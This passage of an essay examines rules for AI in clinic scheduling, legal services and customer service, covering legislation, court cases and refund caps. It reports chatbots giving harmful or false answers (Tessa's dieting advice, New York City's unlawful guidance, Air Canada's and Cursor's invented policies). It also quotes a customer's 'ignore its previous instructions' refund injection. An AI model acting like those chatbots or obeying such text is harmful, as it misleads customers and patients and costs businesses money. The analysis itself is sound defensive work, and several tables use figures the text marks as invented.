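The bottleneck would have been worse for larger services. If a clinician needs two minutes to approve each screening result, a clinic with 40 new patients a month would spend only 80 minutes on approvals. A telehealth company with 100,000 would need more than 3,300 hours, or about twenty full-time clinicians, and would have a strong incentive to cut each approval to ten seconds.

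Nonalgorithmic defends the bottleneck with an example from Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official. Using a counselling agent in moderation may go well, while using it for more than 12 hours a day may go badly, and Nonalgorithmic says a clinician can tell the two apart but software cannot. This isn't convincing, because software can count hours more reliably than a clinician can. A better argument is that someone has to decide what such heavy use means for a particular patient and act on it.

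Legislators passed the bill almost unanimously. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records votes of 39 to 0 in the Senate in May, 74 to 1 in the Assembly on August 30, and 40 to 0 when the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, and LegiScan lists no vote to override him.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), the governor objected in the veto message to how broad the bill's restrictions were, including the requirement that professionals directly approve routine screening determinations. The governor invited further work on ways to preserve professional judgement without imposing all of the bill's requirements.

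The objection has some force. The bill would have let AI add up a score without approval, but a professional would have had to approve the conclusion that a very low score called for an ordinary appointment. A consequence rule could have relaxed that requirement for results where a mistake would do little harm, and kept it for any patient who reported having suicidal thoughts or getting worse. Because the bill defined triage by its purpose alone, it would have required approval in both cases.

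California's AB 1979, which Newsom signed, bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals and requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgement when software informs care. AB 3030's disclaimer rule also still applies. But neither law specifies whether an AI system makes a clinical decision when it moves a worried patient's appointment.

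### Detecting the topic

A clinic can have software check each message for signs that it is about more than scheduling. None of the studies described here measures how often such software misses an urgent sentence in a scheduling request, so the figures below are invented. The example clinic receives 500 scheduling messages a month, of which 20 (4 percent, as in the veterans' threads) need a clinician's attention soon, and its staff take 20 seconds to read each message.

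| Method | Urgent messages missed | Messages staff read | Staff time per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest | 2 | 42 | 14 minutes |
| Detector catches 95 percent and wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest | 1 | 115 | 38 minutes |
| A person reads everything and overlooks 5 percent of urgent messages | 1 | 500 | 2 hours 47 minutes |

On these figures, the more cautious detector saves the clinic about two hours a month. That hardly justifies the work of testing it and monitoring it for changes, so a small clinic should probably have someone read every message. The detector could still help by moving likely urgent messages to the top of the queue where the law allows it, since staff would still read any urgent message it missed, though later.

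A service with 50,000 messages a month faces a harder choice. Reading them all would take about 278 hours. The cautious detector would cut this to 64 hours but miss 100 urgent messages every month. The same miss rate seems tolerable in a clinic, where it affects fewer patients.

To measure the detector's miss rate, a clinic can have a clinician mark the urgent messages among last year's scheduling requests and then run the detector on all of them. But 500 old messages would contain only about 20 urgent ones, so even if the detector caught every one, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent, as with the care robot's 20 trials.

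An Illinois clinic can comply with the ban on detecting mental states by having the software check only whether a message contains anything besides a request, dates and times. If the message does, a person reads it. The software then doesn't need to judge how the patient feels, and most of its mistakes will send a harmless message to the receptionist.

### Narrow scripts

An AI system that can send only prepared replies can't improvise advice. For scheduling, the clinic could show the patient a list of free slots and let them tap one. But if the form has no room for comments, a patient who feels worse has nowhere to say so. It is better to include a text box for comments that always go to staff, along with a question such as "Would you like someone to call you before this appointment?" The patient can then ask for help, and the AI doesn't have to infer that they need it.

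A chatbot's script protects patients only as long as the chatbot follows it. Tessa was a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to people seeking help. In 2023 it encouraged harmful dieting in people with a history of disordered eating. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, explains that Tessa's designers had built it to follow rules, but AI added later bypassed its safeguards.

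Tessa was still doing the same category of work, and a policy that described it as a rule-based support tool would have seemed correct. Many people would regard its advice as ordinary wellness content, but it was dangerous because of who was reading it. The clinic therefore has to consider its own patients when it grades a script, even if another organisation has used that script without trouble.

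A clinic's contract should therefore require the vendor to announce any change that lets a scripted tool generate its own text. Staff can also resend a few test messages after each update, as they would rerun the scribe's mock sessions. If a scripted tool starts to give different answers to the same message, the tool has changed.

### A hand-over rule for the message about Tuesday

The clinic could combine these defences in a short rule for scheduling messages:

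1. If a message contains only a request, dates and times, the AI may book the new slot immediately.
2. If it contains anything else, the AI sends the patient's exact words to the receptionist. It may offer an earlier slot, but it doesn't give up the existing appointment until a person has read the message.
3. The receptionist passes anything about health, medicine or mood to the clinician on duty within an hour, without trying to judge how serious it is.
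4. The AI doesn't comment on the patient's health. It tells the patient who will read the message and by when, and every reply includes a number to call in a crisis.

Keeping the old appointment matters because lengthening the wait is the most harmful thing the AI can do here. Offering an earlier slot is much less risky, and if the AI offers everyone the same slots, it isn't judging who needs them most. The receptionist will see many messages about dentists and school runs, but each will take only a few seconds.

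The rule requires forwarding the patient's own words because a summary could turn "a lot worse" into "wants to reschedule". It specifies a clinician on duty as the recipient because a message in a shared inbox can easily be left with no one responsible for it. An hour should be achievable during the day, since the NHS cancer service's median was 47 minutes, although that service had staff assigned to watch for alerts.

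The clinic has to pay someone to be on call at night and at weekends, or accept a delay in answering messages. If nobody will read the message before Monday morning, the AI's reply should say "Monday morning", so that a patient who can't wait knows to call someone else.

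## Legal work: information, documents and advice

In law offices and courts, as in the clinic's scheduling inbox, a general question can become a request for advice once someone adds a few facts. In most of the United States, anyone may give legal information, which explains what the law says. With few exceptions, only a licensed lawyer may give another person legal advice, which applies the law to that person's situation. Anyone else who does so commits the unauthorised practice of law, though people may always represent themselves.

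Other countries have different rules. In England and Wales, anyone can give most legal advice, and only certain "reserved" activities, such as conducting a court case for someone else, require authorisation.

### One question about a deposit

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit to pay for repainting. Landlords can usually deduct the cost of damage but not of ordinary wear. The tenant then adds facts, one message at a time.

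| The tenant adds | What a full answer has to decide | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | What the general rule is | Information |
| "I lived there for six years and the paint had faded." | Whether this paint counts as ordinary wear | Advice |
| "My lease says tenants pay for repainting." | Whether that clause is valid | Advice |
| "The landlord kept $900 but will return $400 if I sign a release." | Whether the claim is worth more than the offer | Advice |

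If a tenant describes faded paint, a legal helpline's chatbot could reply with a general statement, such as "Ordinary wear includes faded paint." That sentence would be information on a library poster, but the tenant will read it as "you're in the right", which is advice. An inspector who sees only the chatbot's answers can't tell which were advice, so the helpline should keep the questions too.

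The distinction between information and advice is also a poor guide to how much harm a mistake could do. If the chatbot misjudges the deposit, the tenant loses at most $900, but if it gives the wrong deadline for answering an eviction lawsuit, the tenant may lose the case by default and be evicted. A rule that permits information and forbids advice would let the chatbot state the deadline but not assess the deposit, even though an error about the deadline is more dangerous.

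### New York City's chatbot

New York City used a chatbot to give business owners information about city rules. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, and employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips. Both are illegal in the city.

These were general questions, and answering them was the type of work the city had set the chatbot up to do. But if a landlord turns an applicant away because of an answer, the "information" has served as legal advice. That would harm the applicant, who never saw the conversation and couldn't have checked the answer.

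The city kept the chatbot online and warned users not to treat its answers as legal advice. The warning repeated the distinction between information and advice but did not make the answers more accurate. The Markup's evidence came from journalists' test questions, so it shows that the chatbot gave unlawful advice but not that anyone followed it.

### Can a chatbot practise law?

US licensing rules have not always been strict. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that in 1842 New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law. In 1841, by contrast, the Illinois supreme court refused a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, reasoning that the licensing rule protected people from the "mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness" of pretenders. The court based its argument on the risk of errors, even though the rule itself goes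 by category. A second Illinois law, from 1917, bans corporations from providing legal services.

A federal lawsuit in Illinois may decide how the older of these laws applies to chatbots. Nippon Life, an insurer, alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and wanted to reopen it a year later. Her lawyer said the signed release ruled this out. She uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT said she had, and she dismissed her lawyers. Nippon says she then filed two lawsuits, and that ChatGPT wrote all of the more than 60 filings, which contained one invented citation.

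Nippon is suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, for interfering with the settlement, aiding an abuse of the legal process and practising law without a licence. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a tool that improves access to justice, and argues that software which predicts text can't have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require. Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for its product and that the company itself had intentions. Nippon also cites OpenAI's report on the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI described AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

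Kalish thinks OpenAI wants to have it both ways, and that a friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would plainly have broken the law. But Nippon relied on the older licensing statute, which was written for individuals, not the 1917 ban on corporations practicing law. If OpenAI wins on that claim, whether the 1917 law covers chatbots will remain unsettled. The case was still pending in October 2026.

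According to Nippon, Dela Torre's first question was closer to a request for emotional support than a legal query, so a filter for legal terms might have missed it. Most of the alleged harm was to the other side, which had to pay lawyers to answer the filings. A risk grade based only on harm to the user would leave that out.

Many other people are in Dela Torre's position. Kalish cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in over 18 percent of filings by people without lawyers. MultiState reported in April 2026 that states were considering extending their AI licensing rules from therapy to other fields, including legal services.

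### What lawyers may hand over to AI

A lawyer may give both information and advice, so the traditional distinction between them doesn't help a law office decide what its own AI may do. Bar guidance focuses instead on the lawyer's responsibility. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the existing duties of competence, confidentiality and supervision to generative AI. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, quotes two of its main points, that firms "must establish clear policies" on permitted use and that the level of checking depends on the tool and the task.

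The second point resembles a consequence rule. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts need not read every contract if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. A firm that follows this approach still has to decide how large the test should be. As with the clinic's note summaries, 100 flawless results would rule out only error rates above about 3 percent.

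Dozens of federal and state courts also require lawyers to disclose AI use and verify citations, according to Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law*. These orders vary by judge, so a law office has to check the rules for each case. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for its whole region but decided against it.

California has now put similar duties into a statute. Governor Newsom signed SB 574 on September 30, 2026, the same day he vetoed the therapy bill. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) summarises the main duties. Lawyers may not delegate the practice of law to generative AI. They must take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct its mistakes, and they may not enter confidential information into an AI system, subject to conditions in the law. An earlier draft applied this last duty only to "public"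 AI systems, but the legislature removed that word. A firm should therefore read the conditions before it puts client files into even a private system.

It is hard to define what counts as "delegating" work to AI. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the law stops lawyers from "fully handing over" core work such as drafting briefs. Holland & Knight, a law firm quoted in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026), thinks AI may still help with research, drafting and correspondence if lawyers remain responsible for the legal judgement. A lawyer who has AI write a whole motion and then rewrites the argument probably complies, while one who skims the draft for ten minutes and signs it may not. An investigator would struggle to tell from the finished document which of these the lawyer had done.

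SB 574's rule on citations is much easier to enforce. A lawyer responsible for a filing must personally verify every citation in it. Holland & Knight points out that this applies whether the citation came from AI, a junior colleague or an old brief. The rule targets a specific error, so nobody needs to establish how the lawyer wrote the document. Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology calls the law largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules. That seems right for the citation rule, since courts were already punishing lawyers for invented cases.

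### Court offices and judges

Court policies usually separate running a court from deciding cases. The Daily Journal's *California AI rules for lawyers and arbitrators pass Senate, head to Assembly* describes California as one of the first US court systems to adopt rules on generative AI, in late 2025. Any court there that allows the technology must have a policy for staff and for judges' work other than deciding cases. A separate standard for judges deciding cases is only advisory. The mandatory rule therefore applies to the lower-stakes work, probably because court systems are reluctant to tell judges how to reach a decision.

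An early draft of SB 574 would have required judges to disclose when they or their staff relied on generative AI for a ruling. The legislature dropped this requirement and instead told the Judicial Council, which sets court rules, to revisit the standard publicly as the technology develops.

Guidance for judges in England and Wales suggests using AI for summaries, presentations and emails, but recommends against using it for legal research or analysis. It is odd to treat summaries as one of the safer tasks, because a judge may never notice a fact that the summary left out.

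The EU's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction between information and advice. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law "to a concrete set of facts". The preamble excludes "purely ancillary administrative activities" that don't affect justice in individual cases, such as removing names from judgments or handling messages between staff.

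Whether court software counts as ancillary depends partly on the consequences of its task, even when the task looks administrative. If scheduling software sets a tenant's hearing for the week after the eviction, for example, it affects the case as much as a ruling would. A court should therefore check what depends on the hearing date before treating the software as ancillary.

### Invented citations

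Finding cases for a lawyer is research support, and most policies permit it. But generative AI sometimes invents a case or attributes a false quotation to a real one, and these errors can end up in a court filing.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such material. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill reports that the database listed 2,184 by October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Of the US entries, 885 involved people without lawyers. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and there were already 361 for 2026.

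These figures are not error rates, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate or how many fakes went unnoticed. Part of the increase may come from judges and opponents checking more often. Not every entry is a punishment. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US entries that involve lawyers. Where the database gives a payment amount, it found a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000.

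Specialist software reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that put the hallucination rate of leading legal research tools at 17 to 33 percent. They counted misdescriptions of real sources as well as invented cases, and the products they tested are now old. But in April 2026 a federal appeals court was still dealing with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a research tool sold by Westlaw. A policy that bans only ChatGPT for research would not have prevented that.

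Charlotin's entry for *H. C. v. Contreras*, from May 2026, suggests how research support can affect a ruling when neither the lawyer nor the judge looks up the source. The entry names both a lawyer and a judge, and lists one fabricated case. The California Court of Appeal reversed the judgment and sent the case back. AI use in that case is inferred, not confirmed.

Checking that cited cases exist takes little time compared with most forms of human review. Suppose a brief has 30 citations and the AI invents 2 percent of them, so the chance of at least one fake is about 45 percent. Looking up each case takes perhaps three minutes, or an hour and a half in total. Reading each case closely enough to confirm that it supports the argument takes longer, but a lawyer who only checks that the cases exist will miss subtler errors.

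A firm also needs a plan for when a fake citation gets through. In two appeals that Vaquill describes, the judges wrote that the lawyers might have, or probably would have, received lighter penalties if they had been open about the error. In a third case, lawyers deleted the fake citations but kept the legal claims they had supposedly supported, which the court called a cover-up.

### Garfield.Law and small debts

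Some regulators let AI do work that would normally belong to lawyers and limit the damage in other ways. In 2025 the SRA, the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm there to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. It helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, guiding them through the small claims process as far as trial. The SRA described several safeguards:

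- The system can't propose case law, because of the risk of invented citations.
- It takes each step only after the client approves it.
- Named solicitors answer for all its output and for anything that goes wrong.
- Claims get closer oversight in the launch phase, and the firm must carry insurance.

The first safeguard has little downside, because a claim for an unpaid bill usually depends on the contract and the invoices. The second is weaker than it sounds, because a plumber can confirm that the invoice is for £600 but may not recognise a legal mistake. Perhaps for this reason, lawyers also check documents that the language model helped to write, as the firm's co-founder Philip Young told Thomas (2026) in *Future of law*. A separate rule-based program controls the overall process.

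Young also says that lawyers rarely need to change anything, so the human reviewer may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". Young may be right about routine letters, but lawyers would also make few changes if they had stopped reading carefully, like the clinicians who sign AI notes unedited. Adding a few deliberate errors to the drafts would help show whether the lawyers are still checking them.

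Young's brother-in-law, a plumber, told Legal Futures (*SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*) that he usually wrote off unpaid bills because chasing them through the courts cost too much. Without AI, people like him often make no claim at all. But the limit on the amount claimed protects the client better than the other party, because someone who ignores a mistaken claim can end up with a court judgment that damages their credit record.

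The SRA seems to be limiting how often errors happen at least as much as how severe they are. Garfield's £10,000 limit seems to reflect the firm's service and the small claims system, since the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists the firm as licensed for five types of reserved work, including probate. In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, which works on immigration. Low stakes don't easily explain that approval, because a mistake about a visa can lead to someone losing their job or their right to stay. Daniel Lundqvist, a lawyer quoted by Thomas, says the SRA allows AI-led work only in "narrow, standardised areas of law". LawFairy applies fixed rules to objective criteria and passes matters such as credibility to a person.

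### Utah's legal sandbox

Utah's Supreme Court launched a regulatory sandbox in 2020, a programme that lets companies test, under supervision, services that the ordinary rules would forbid. Firms owned by non-lawyers can take part, and services can be delivered by software or by trained non-lawyers. The court regulates participants by risk and watches for three harms listed in the Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form*: consumers get a wrong legal result, fail to use their legal rights because of ignorance or bad advice, or buy a service they don't need.

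*Utah Sandbox Evaluation*, by IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, reports 14 complaints in more than 76,000 services by January 2024. Nine of the complaints involved one of the three harms, or about one such complaint for every 8,400 services. Three audits of moderately innovative services found no substantial harm and rated the quality at least satisfactory.

The audits are the better evidence, because clients often can't tell that legal advice was bad. Someone who lost a right through ignorance is especially unlikely to complain. If only one harmed client in 100 complained, nine complaints would mean 900 harmed clients, or about 1.2 percent. IAALS also isn't neutral, since Utah based the sandbox largely on a model IAALS published in 2019.

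These figures are even weaker as evidence about AI. The share of delivery models that involved lawyers rose from 72 to 79 percent. The complaint figures also cover many services that did not involve generative AI, and they end before today's systems existed. They suggest that a regulator can relax the rules on who provides legal services without drawing many complaints. To judge whether a chatbot can safely advise tenants, a regulator would need separate figures for services in which no lawyer took part.

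### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to have a neutral person decide it privately instead of going to court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI system that drafts these decisions, which are called awards. The association initially limited the system to construction disputes with two parties and no live testimony, and required both sides to opt in (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived* (2025) reports that the system was trained on more than 1,500 past awards and points out that the documents-only limit excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is believable. The service has since expanded to commercial disputes.

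The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the process. The AI summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties correct the summaries. The AI then summarises the main issues for a human arbitrator to edit, and analyses them for the arbitrator to comment on. Once the arbitrator has commented, the AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award.

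Hiding the draft makes errors harder to catch. The parties know the case best and have good reason to look for mistakes, but they can correct only the summaries. The arbitrator can correct the reasoning before the AI drafts the award, but at each stage works on text the AI has already written. This text may still influence the result, since doctors who edited AI drafts in the Boston experiment ended up with replies much like those drafts.

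Mistakes in arbitration are also hard to undo, because US courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. David Horton, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough. A small builder may therefore have no appeal from a wrong decision, so a small dispute can carry a fairly severe risk for them.

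Courts have barely begun to consider how much help an arbitrator may take from AI. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the losing side claimed that an arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the case, but a California federal court dismissed the challenge in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an award for overreliance on AI.

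SB 574 takes the opposite approach from the association. From January it will bar arbitrators in California from delegating "any part" of their decision-making to generative AI, whatever the amount in dispute and even if both parties agree. Reed Smith, in *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026), interpreted an early draft as ruling out the AI arbitrator in the state. The association could answer that a person makes every decision and the AI only analyses and drafts. It is unclear whether drafting the reasons counts as "part" of deciding, and federal arbitration law may limit what a state can forbid.

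The association says the system makes cases 20 to 25 percent faster and at least 35 percent cheaper. But Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued any awards by March 2026, when the association was already promoting savings of this size. Bloomberg Government had also reported an estimated fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, which is a larger cut at most points in those ranges. These figures are closer to advertising than evidence until the association publishes results from completed cases, including the number of cases and how it chose the comparison group.

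### Where errors come to light

The best-documented harm in legal work comes from research support and public information, which a simple category rule would permit. Schemes that limit the work in other ways have much less harm on record. This does not show that they are that much safer, because errors are much more likely to be discovered in some settings than in others. An opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look up every citation, and a judge who finds a fake may write a public decision about it. Arbitration is confidential, so errors there are less likely to become public. A client in Utah who got poor advice may never find out, and someone who wrongly receives a small debt claim may simply pay it.

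Debt claims would be a good place to collect better evidence, since courts already record their outcomes. The SRA could compare Garfield's claims with similar ones from solicitors and from businesses that represent themselves. It would need the share of claims that succeed, the money recovered after fees, and the number of judgments courts later set aside. The last figure matters most for defendants, who did not choose to use the AI.

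## Customer service: what the AI may say and what it may do

Shops, airlines and phone companies tend to let AI talk to customers first and restrict what it may do with their money and accounts. This is the reverse of the therapy laws, which let AI do office work but restrict what it may say to patients. Some people in the industry expect AI to handle all customer conversations. Mitchell (2025), in *US Senators Propose Bill to Mandate the Right to Human Customer Service*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a future in which human customer service is "totally, totally gone".

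This makes sense for a company, because many of its conversations are about things like late parcels, where a wrong answer rarely does much damage. However, every wrongly paid refund costs money. The usual solution is a rule that grades each action separately by its consequences.

### Grading each tool

An AI agent might have one tool for looking up orders and another for paying refunds. OpenAI's developer guide, *A practical guide to building agents*, recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk. The rating depends on whether the tool can change data or only read it, whether the action can be reversed, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. Before a high-risk tool runs, the system can pause for an automatic check or hand over to a person.

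The guide says that cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments should trigger human oversight until the company has reason to trust the agent. It also recommends handing over to a person when the agent has failed several times to understand what the customer wants. The guide is undated and the models it names are well out of date, but its method doesn't depend on the model.

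One of its examples shows why each tool should be graded, rather than the job as a whole. An "order management" agent has one tool that tracks orders and another that starts refunds. A category rule that permitted order management would permit both.

Here is how an imagined online shop might grade five tools:

| Tool | Worst likely error | Can staff undo it? | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | A stranger learns a customer's address | No | AI alone, after the customer signs in |
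| Change a delivery address | The parcel goes to a thief | Only before dispatch | AI alone before dispatch, after the customer enters a code sent to their phone |
| Cancel an order | The customer loses an item that then sells out | Sometimes | AI, after the customer confirms |
| Pay a refund | The shop pays a false claim | Rarely | AI up to a cap, staff above it |
| Change the account's email address | A thief takes over the account | Often too late | Staff only |

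The first row shows that a tool that only reads data can still do harm, because nobody can undo the disclosure once a stranger has the address.

The table uses two kinds of approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar pair in Amazon's product for building agents. With "user confirmation", a person approves the proposed action. With "return of control", a person can change the details or add context before the action runs. A customer's confirmation works well for a cancellation, because the customer knows which order they meant, but it is useless for a refund, because anyone asking for money will say yes.

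The shop should build its limits into the payment software as well as the AI's instructions. OpenAI gives the example of a customer who tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send a $1,000 refund. If the payment software rejects any refund over the cap, the AI can't send one even if the message persuades it.

### Setting a refund cap

Suppose, using invented figures, that the shop gets 2,000 refund requests a month and the AI wrongly approves 3 percent of them. A staff member can review a request in five minutes, at a cost of $2.50, and catches 80 percent of the wrong approvals.

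| Size of refund | Requests per month | Average refund | Wrongly paid without review | Cost of reviewing all | Loss that review prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 1,600 | $20 | $960 | $4,000 | $768 |
| $50 to $200 | 300 | $100 | $900 | $750 | $720 |
| Over $200 | 100 | $400 | $1,200 | $250 | $960 |

Reviewing the small refunds would cost about five times what it saves, but for the large ones the savings would be nearly four times the cost. Review breaks even when the refund times 3 percent times 80 percent equals $2.50, which is a refund of about $104. The shop therefore lets the AI pay refunds of up to $100 without review.

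This depends on how good the reviewers are. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in businesses, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state as an assumption. If the shop's reviewers caught only 30 percent of wrong approvals, the break-even point would rise to about $278, and reviewing anything smaller would lose money.

Reviewers also need to see the context behind the AI's proposed decision. "Kettle arrived broken, refund $140" looks reasonable unless the reviewer can see that the same customer has reported four broken kettles this year. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points out that frequent approval requests can lower the quality of review, so a very low cap could lead reviewers to miss more errors.

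### Many small refunds

The purpose of the cap is to have a person look before the shop loses a significant sum, but many small refunds can add up to one. A customer could order five $90 lamps, report each one missing in a separate chat and collect $450. Someone who has worked out which stories the AI accepts could make one $90 claim from each of 40 accounts and collect $3,600 in a day. *Agent-Native Applications* lists accumulating cost among the patterns that can trigger a manual review, so the shop could add limits on totals:

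| Limit on what the AI may pay alone | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per refund | One large mistake | The five lamps |
| $150 per customer in 30 days | The lamps, after the first | The 40 accounts |
| $3,000 per day for the whole shop | The 40 accounts, after 17 to 33 claims | A small overpayment repeated all month |

The range in the last row depends on the time of day. If half of the middle group's refunds are under $100 and those refunds average $75, the AI normally pays out about $1,440 a day. The daily limit then leaves room for 33 false claims just after midnight, but only 17 late in the evening, after most of the day's usual refunds. Once the shop reaches the limit, honest customers also have to wait for staff until the next day.

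No limit in the table would catch a small, steady error. Suppose an update leads the AI to refund a $5 delivery charge to anyone who complains, and it makes 60 of these refunds a day. This costs the shop $9,000 a month but adds only $300 to the daily total. Someone has to read a random sample of small refunds to find the error.

Caps also do nothing about refunds the AI wrongly refuses, which would look like savings in the shop's accounts. The average request in this example is for $51, so if the AI wrongly refused 5 percent of requests, 100 customers a month would lose about $5,100 in total. That is more than the $3,060 the shop would lose to wrong approvals with no review.

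### When words alone cost money

A company can lose money through what its AI says, even if the AI can't make payments. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, found that the chatbot said customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that contradicted this.

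Moffatt bought full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction within a week of the first booking. The airline would not pay, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it carelessly, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and said customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another.

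Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 and would have paid $979.48 at the bereavement rate, so the tribunal awarded the difference of $650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02, in Canadian dollars.

This decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly. It relied on terms in its contract without producing them, so a company that produces a clear term might do better. Still, the chatbot cost the airline money by describing a refund, and nothing in the decision suggests that it was able to pay one.

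False statements can also drive customers away. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, invented a policy limiting each subscription to one device. Some users said they had cancelled because of it.

A company that grades only its tools can overlook this risk, because it may not think of answering a question as using a tool. Anthropic judged that only 0.8 percent of the agent actions in its sample were irreversible, but its example was sending an email to a customer, which is routine in customer service. About 80 percent of the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. These figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. They are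 also weak evidence about customer service, which made up at most a few percent of the sample.

A company can treat statements about money, deadlines and entitlements as actions. For these topics, the AI would use wording that staff have approved, and pass the question to a person if none of it fits. A link to the correct policy isn't enough, since Air Canada's chatbot provided one and the airline was still held liable for the chatbot's wrong answer.

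Benchmarks for customer-service agents mostly test actions. In τ-bench, one model plays the agent, another plays the customer, and software checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. When the benchmark came out in 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. By August 2025, GPT-5 was scoring about 97 percent on the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. An agent with a 97 percent success rate would still mishandle 60 of the shop's 2,000 refund requests each month. An agent could also pass a benchmark task after making a false promise, if the promise didn't change the database.

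### When a person takes over

Many companies rely on staff to rescue conversations that go wrong. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this practice at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. In August 2024 the company randomly chose 302 of 647 customer-service workers to supervise an AI agent. The agent handled standard problems, which made up about 6 percent of all chats in the study, and the workers handled the rest themselves. An algorithm passed a chat to the worker when it detected a frustrated customer or a problem the AI couldn't solve. Workers could also step in whenever they chose.

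Chats about the standard problems were 17 percent shorter than in the control group, and customers were about as likely to contact the company again about the same issue within a week. But their ratings were 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Ratings rose by 0.09 points in the chats that the supervising workers handled themselves, apparently because the workers could give those customers more attention.

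Wang and colleagues also compared the AI's chats with similar ones that people had handled from start to finish:

| How the AI's chat went | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | 65% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| Algorithm flagged a problem beyond the AI | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
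| Algorithm flagged a frustrated customer | 9% | 41% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |

When the AI finished a chat alone, it seems to have solved the problem about as often as a person would, yet customers liked the service much less. Wang and colleagues think the likely cause was how the AI communicated. Someone applying a rule based only on the AI's actions would find nothing wrong with these chats.

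Human takeover worked least well with frustrated customers. The algorithm tended to flag these chats late, and workers then replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers had come to believe these chats could not be saved. The company also paid a flat rate for each of these chats, with no bonus for quality, so workers had little reason to spend longer on a difficult one.

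The figures for frustrated customers probably overstate the harm. The company assigned workers at random, but the algorithm picked these chats because the customer was already unhappy, and the matched human chats weren't picked for that reason. Some of those customers would have given a low rating anyway. The AI is also more than two years old, so the experiment is better evidence about supervision than about what today's systems can do.

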